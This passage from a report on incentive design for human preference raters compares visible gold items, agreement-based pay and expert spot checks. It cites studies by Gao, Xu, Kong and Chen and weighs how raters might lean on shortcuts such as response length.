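| Regular visible gold, with warnings for poor work | 75.5 |
| Regular visible gold, with a bonus for good work | 74.7 |
| Improved visible gold | 79.3 |

The difference between warnings and bonuses was not statistically significant. Workers on low base pay with a later bonus scored about 14 points below those on ordinary pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers were reluctant to do extra work without guaranteed pay, even for a client with a 99% approval rate.

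The improved version displayed each worker's running score and offered bonuses at two levels. It also gave an extra gold item to anyone who had just failed one, and blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low average. The researchers introduced these changes together, so it is unclear which helped. Many workers also left after meeting a few visible gold items, so some of the improvement may be due to which workers stayed.

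Accuracy stayed steady when gold items continued throughout the work, but when they all came at the start, it declined as people went on working, much as it did without any visible gold items. Regular testing used 20 of every 100 tasks, while a schedule that started with frequent tests and then spaced them out needed only 11.

Preference raters would probably learn less from visible gold than workers who draw boxes around faces. A worker who missed a face can see the mistake once the correct box appears, but a rater who sees "B is better" has to guess why, and may decide that length is the reason if the longer response has won several times. Visible gold therefore needs to be carefully balanced on features such as length, and each answer needs a short explanation. Showing the answers also lets raters report ones they think are wrong. Raters can come to recognise reused gold items, so the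 vendor needs a steady supply of new ones.

### Paying raters for agreement

Gold items need an answer key, which is expensive to write and may not exist for questions of taste. *Peer prediction* needs no key because it pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. The simplest version pays two raters whenever they choose the same response. Since everyone could earn that payment by always choosing response A, better versions subtract the agreement that would occur anyway, which can be estimated from how often two raters' answers match on different pairs.

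Suppose each careful rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The better response is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the longer one.

| What all the raters do | Agree on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always pick response A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Judge carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Pick the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

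The subtraction makes it pointless to choose A every time, but choosing the longer response still pays almost three times as much as careful judgement. Raters don't have to coordinate to do this, because they can all see which response is longer.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that the difficulty is general. For every payment rule that uses only raters' reports and doesn't require advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed, there are situations in which all raters would be better off ignoring quality. Suppose raters' views of some easily judged feature agree in exactly the same pattern as their careful judgements of quality. The rule must pay equally for both because it uses only the reports. Raters then gain by reporting on the easily judged feature, which saves them the effort of reading.

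A vendor can break the tie by having experts label some of the tasks. Gao and colleagues compared two payment schemes that use these labels. Both reward raters for matching the expert on labeled tasks. On the other tasks, one scheme pays a flat amount and the other pays by peer prediction.

In the earlier figures, careful judgement takes 8 extra minutes per task and matches the expert 80% of the time, while following length matches 50% of the time. Matching the expert earns 60 minutes' pay. If pay for unchecked tasks is flat, careful judgement is worthwhile once experts check 8 / (60 × 0.3), or 44%, of tasks. If the vendor instead pays 10 minutes multiplied by the agreement score on unchecked tasks, the necessary share of checks depends on what the other raters are doing.

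| Pay on unchecked tasks | Other raters | Tasks that experts must check |
|---|---|---:|
| Flat | Makes no difference | 44% |
| Based on agreement | Judge carefully | 38% |
| Based on agreement | Follow length | 57% |

Paying raters for agreeing with each other reinforces whatever the group already does. If the group is careful, this pay reduces the number of expert checks needed, but a lone careful rater in a group that picks the longer response loses the agreement pay. Experts would have to check 53% of tasks for the whole group to earn more from judging carefully than from picking the longer response, after accounting for the extra time that careful judgement takes.

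That last figure is closest to the standard that Gao and colleagues used. They proved that, by this standard, combining checks with peer prediction takes at least as many checks as combining them with flat pay, provided that reporting the low-effort signal would pay better if nobody checked and effort were no burden. The peer-prediction rules they examined met this condition under their assumptions. They had already spent three years using checks with flat pay for peer grading in a large class, with teaching assistants as the experts, and reported that it worked well.

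### Can better formulas fix agreement pay?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spot Check Equivalence* that Gao and colleagues were too pessimistic. They measure a peer-prediction scheme by the share of tasks a vendor would have to check against the truth to motivate raters equally well. In one simulation, 50 raters each labelled 50 of 500 items, with five raters per item. When raters worked at 60% of full effort, simple agreement did better than checking 60% of the items, and several more elaborate formulas were equivalent to checking slightly less than 50%.

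These results depend on how careless raters behave. The simulated raters honestly reported what they saw, and those who made no effort answered at random. Random answers often disagree, so agreement was a good sign of effort. But raters who all choose by length agree perfectly without effort. Even in the simulation, peer prediction was weak when everyone was careless, because each rater's score then depended on other raters' poor answers.

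Xu and colleagues also object that Gao and colleagues fixed the reward in advance. In the example above, doubling the reward for matching an expert would cut the checks needed with flat pay from 44% to 22%. Xu and colleagues prefer tournaments, which pay raters by rank and can motivate more effort for the same money. But tournaments may also encourage people to conform, as Nyman and Cummins's model of competing employees suggests.

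The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest about raters who judge by an easier signal than the one they were asked to assess. Xu and colleagues accept that this could be a serious problem in practice, and give the example of people who label chatbot responses by how authoritative they sound because checking the truth is harder. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive responses, so it looks unsafe to assume that careless raters make random errors in preference labels.

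Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, tried to solve the problem by changing what raters report. In their example, each person grading an essay judges its quality correctly 70% of the time, its writing 90% of the time and its length every time. Two graders would then agree 58% of the time on quality, 82% on writing and 100% on length. Ordinary peer prediction would therefore pay them least for judging quality, which matters most.

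Their scheme lets people give their own answer and predict what someone less careful would say. Asked which American state is closest to Africa, an expert can answer Maine and predict that most people will say Florida. Similarly, a rater could choose the short ibuprofen answer and predict that someone who only skimmed the pair would choose the long one. The payments favour information that takes more effort to obtain, so the expert no longer has to say Florida to agree with everyone else.

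The scheme assumes that careful people know what careless people would answer. This seems likely for length, and Xu and colleagues mention a later experiment that found some evidence of such layers of thinking. It seems less likely for a confident tone, which may influence careful raters without their noticing. The vendor must also know in advance which judgements are shallow and which are deep, or collect enough labels to work it out. Asking for a prediction on every pair would take raters extra time.

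Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for comparisons, including those used to train language models. It needs only one comparison from each rater and combines bonuses with penalties. The rule assumes that preferences follow a consistent order: if raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C at least as often as in either of those comparisons. Honest reporting then pays more than any other strategy that all raters might share. This guarantee covers raters who hide or distort their judgement of quality. It is unlikely to help if they all judge by length instead, because length also follows a consistent order.

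*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score AI models' answers by how well they help another model predict a third model's answer. But for preference raters, it is safer to use agreement to decide which pairs to look at again than to set pay.

### Comparing the designs

The costs below are based on an assumed 12 minutes per label, for raters and experts alike, and 100 tasks per rater. They exclude the cost of writing gold items, which a vendor can spread over many raters.

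| Design | What it rewards | What defeats it | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced gold items | Matching the answer key on clear pairs | Length, if longer responses usually win | 4 hours of rater time for 20 items |
| Balanced gold items | Judging clear pairs by something other than the balanced cues | Tone or any other unbalanced cue, and cues that raters use only on close pairs | The same, plus more expert time to find suitable pairs |
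| Visible gold | Learning the answer key quickly | Any cue that the answer key favours | 2.2 to 4 hours of rater time, and a steady supply of new items |
| Repeated pairs | Giving the same answer twice | Any cue that a rater applies consistently | 1 to 1.6 hours of rater time for 5 to 8 repeats |
| Agreement pay | Matching other raters | Length, formatting or any other cue that everyone can see | 20 hours of a second rater's time, if every pair needs two labels |
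| Agreement pay with predictions of careless answers | Judgement that goes beyond a first impression | A cue that careful raters don't recognise as a shortcut | The same, plus time for the predictions |
| Random expert checks, with flat pay otherwise | Matching a blind expert label | A cue that the experts also follow | 4 hours of expert time for 20 checks |
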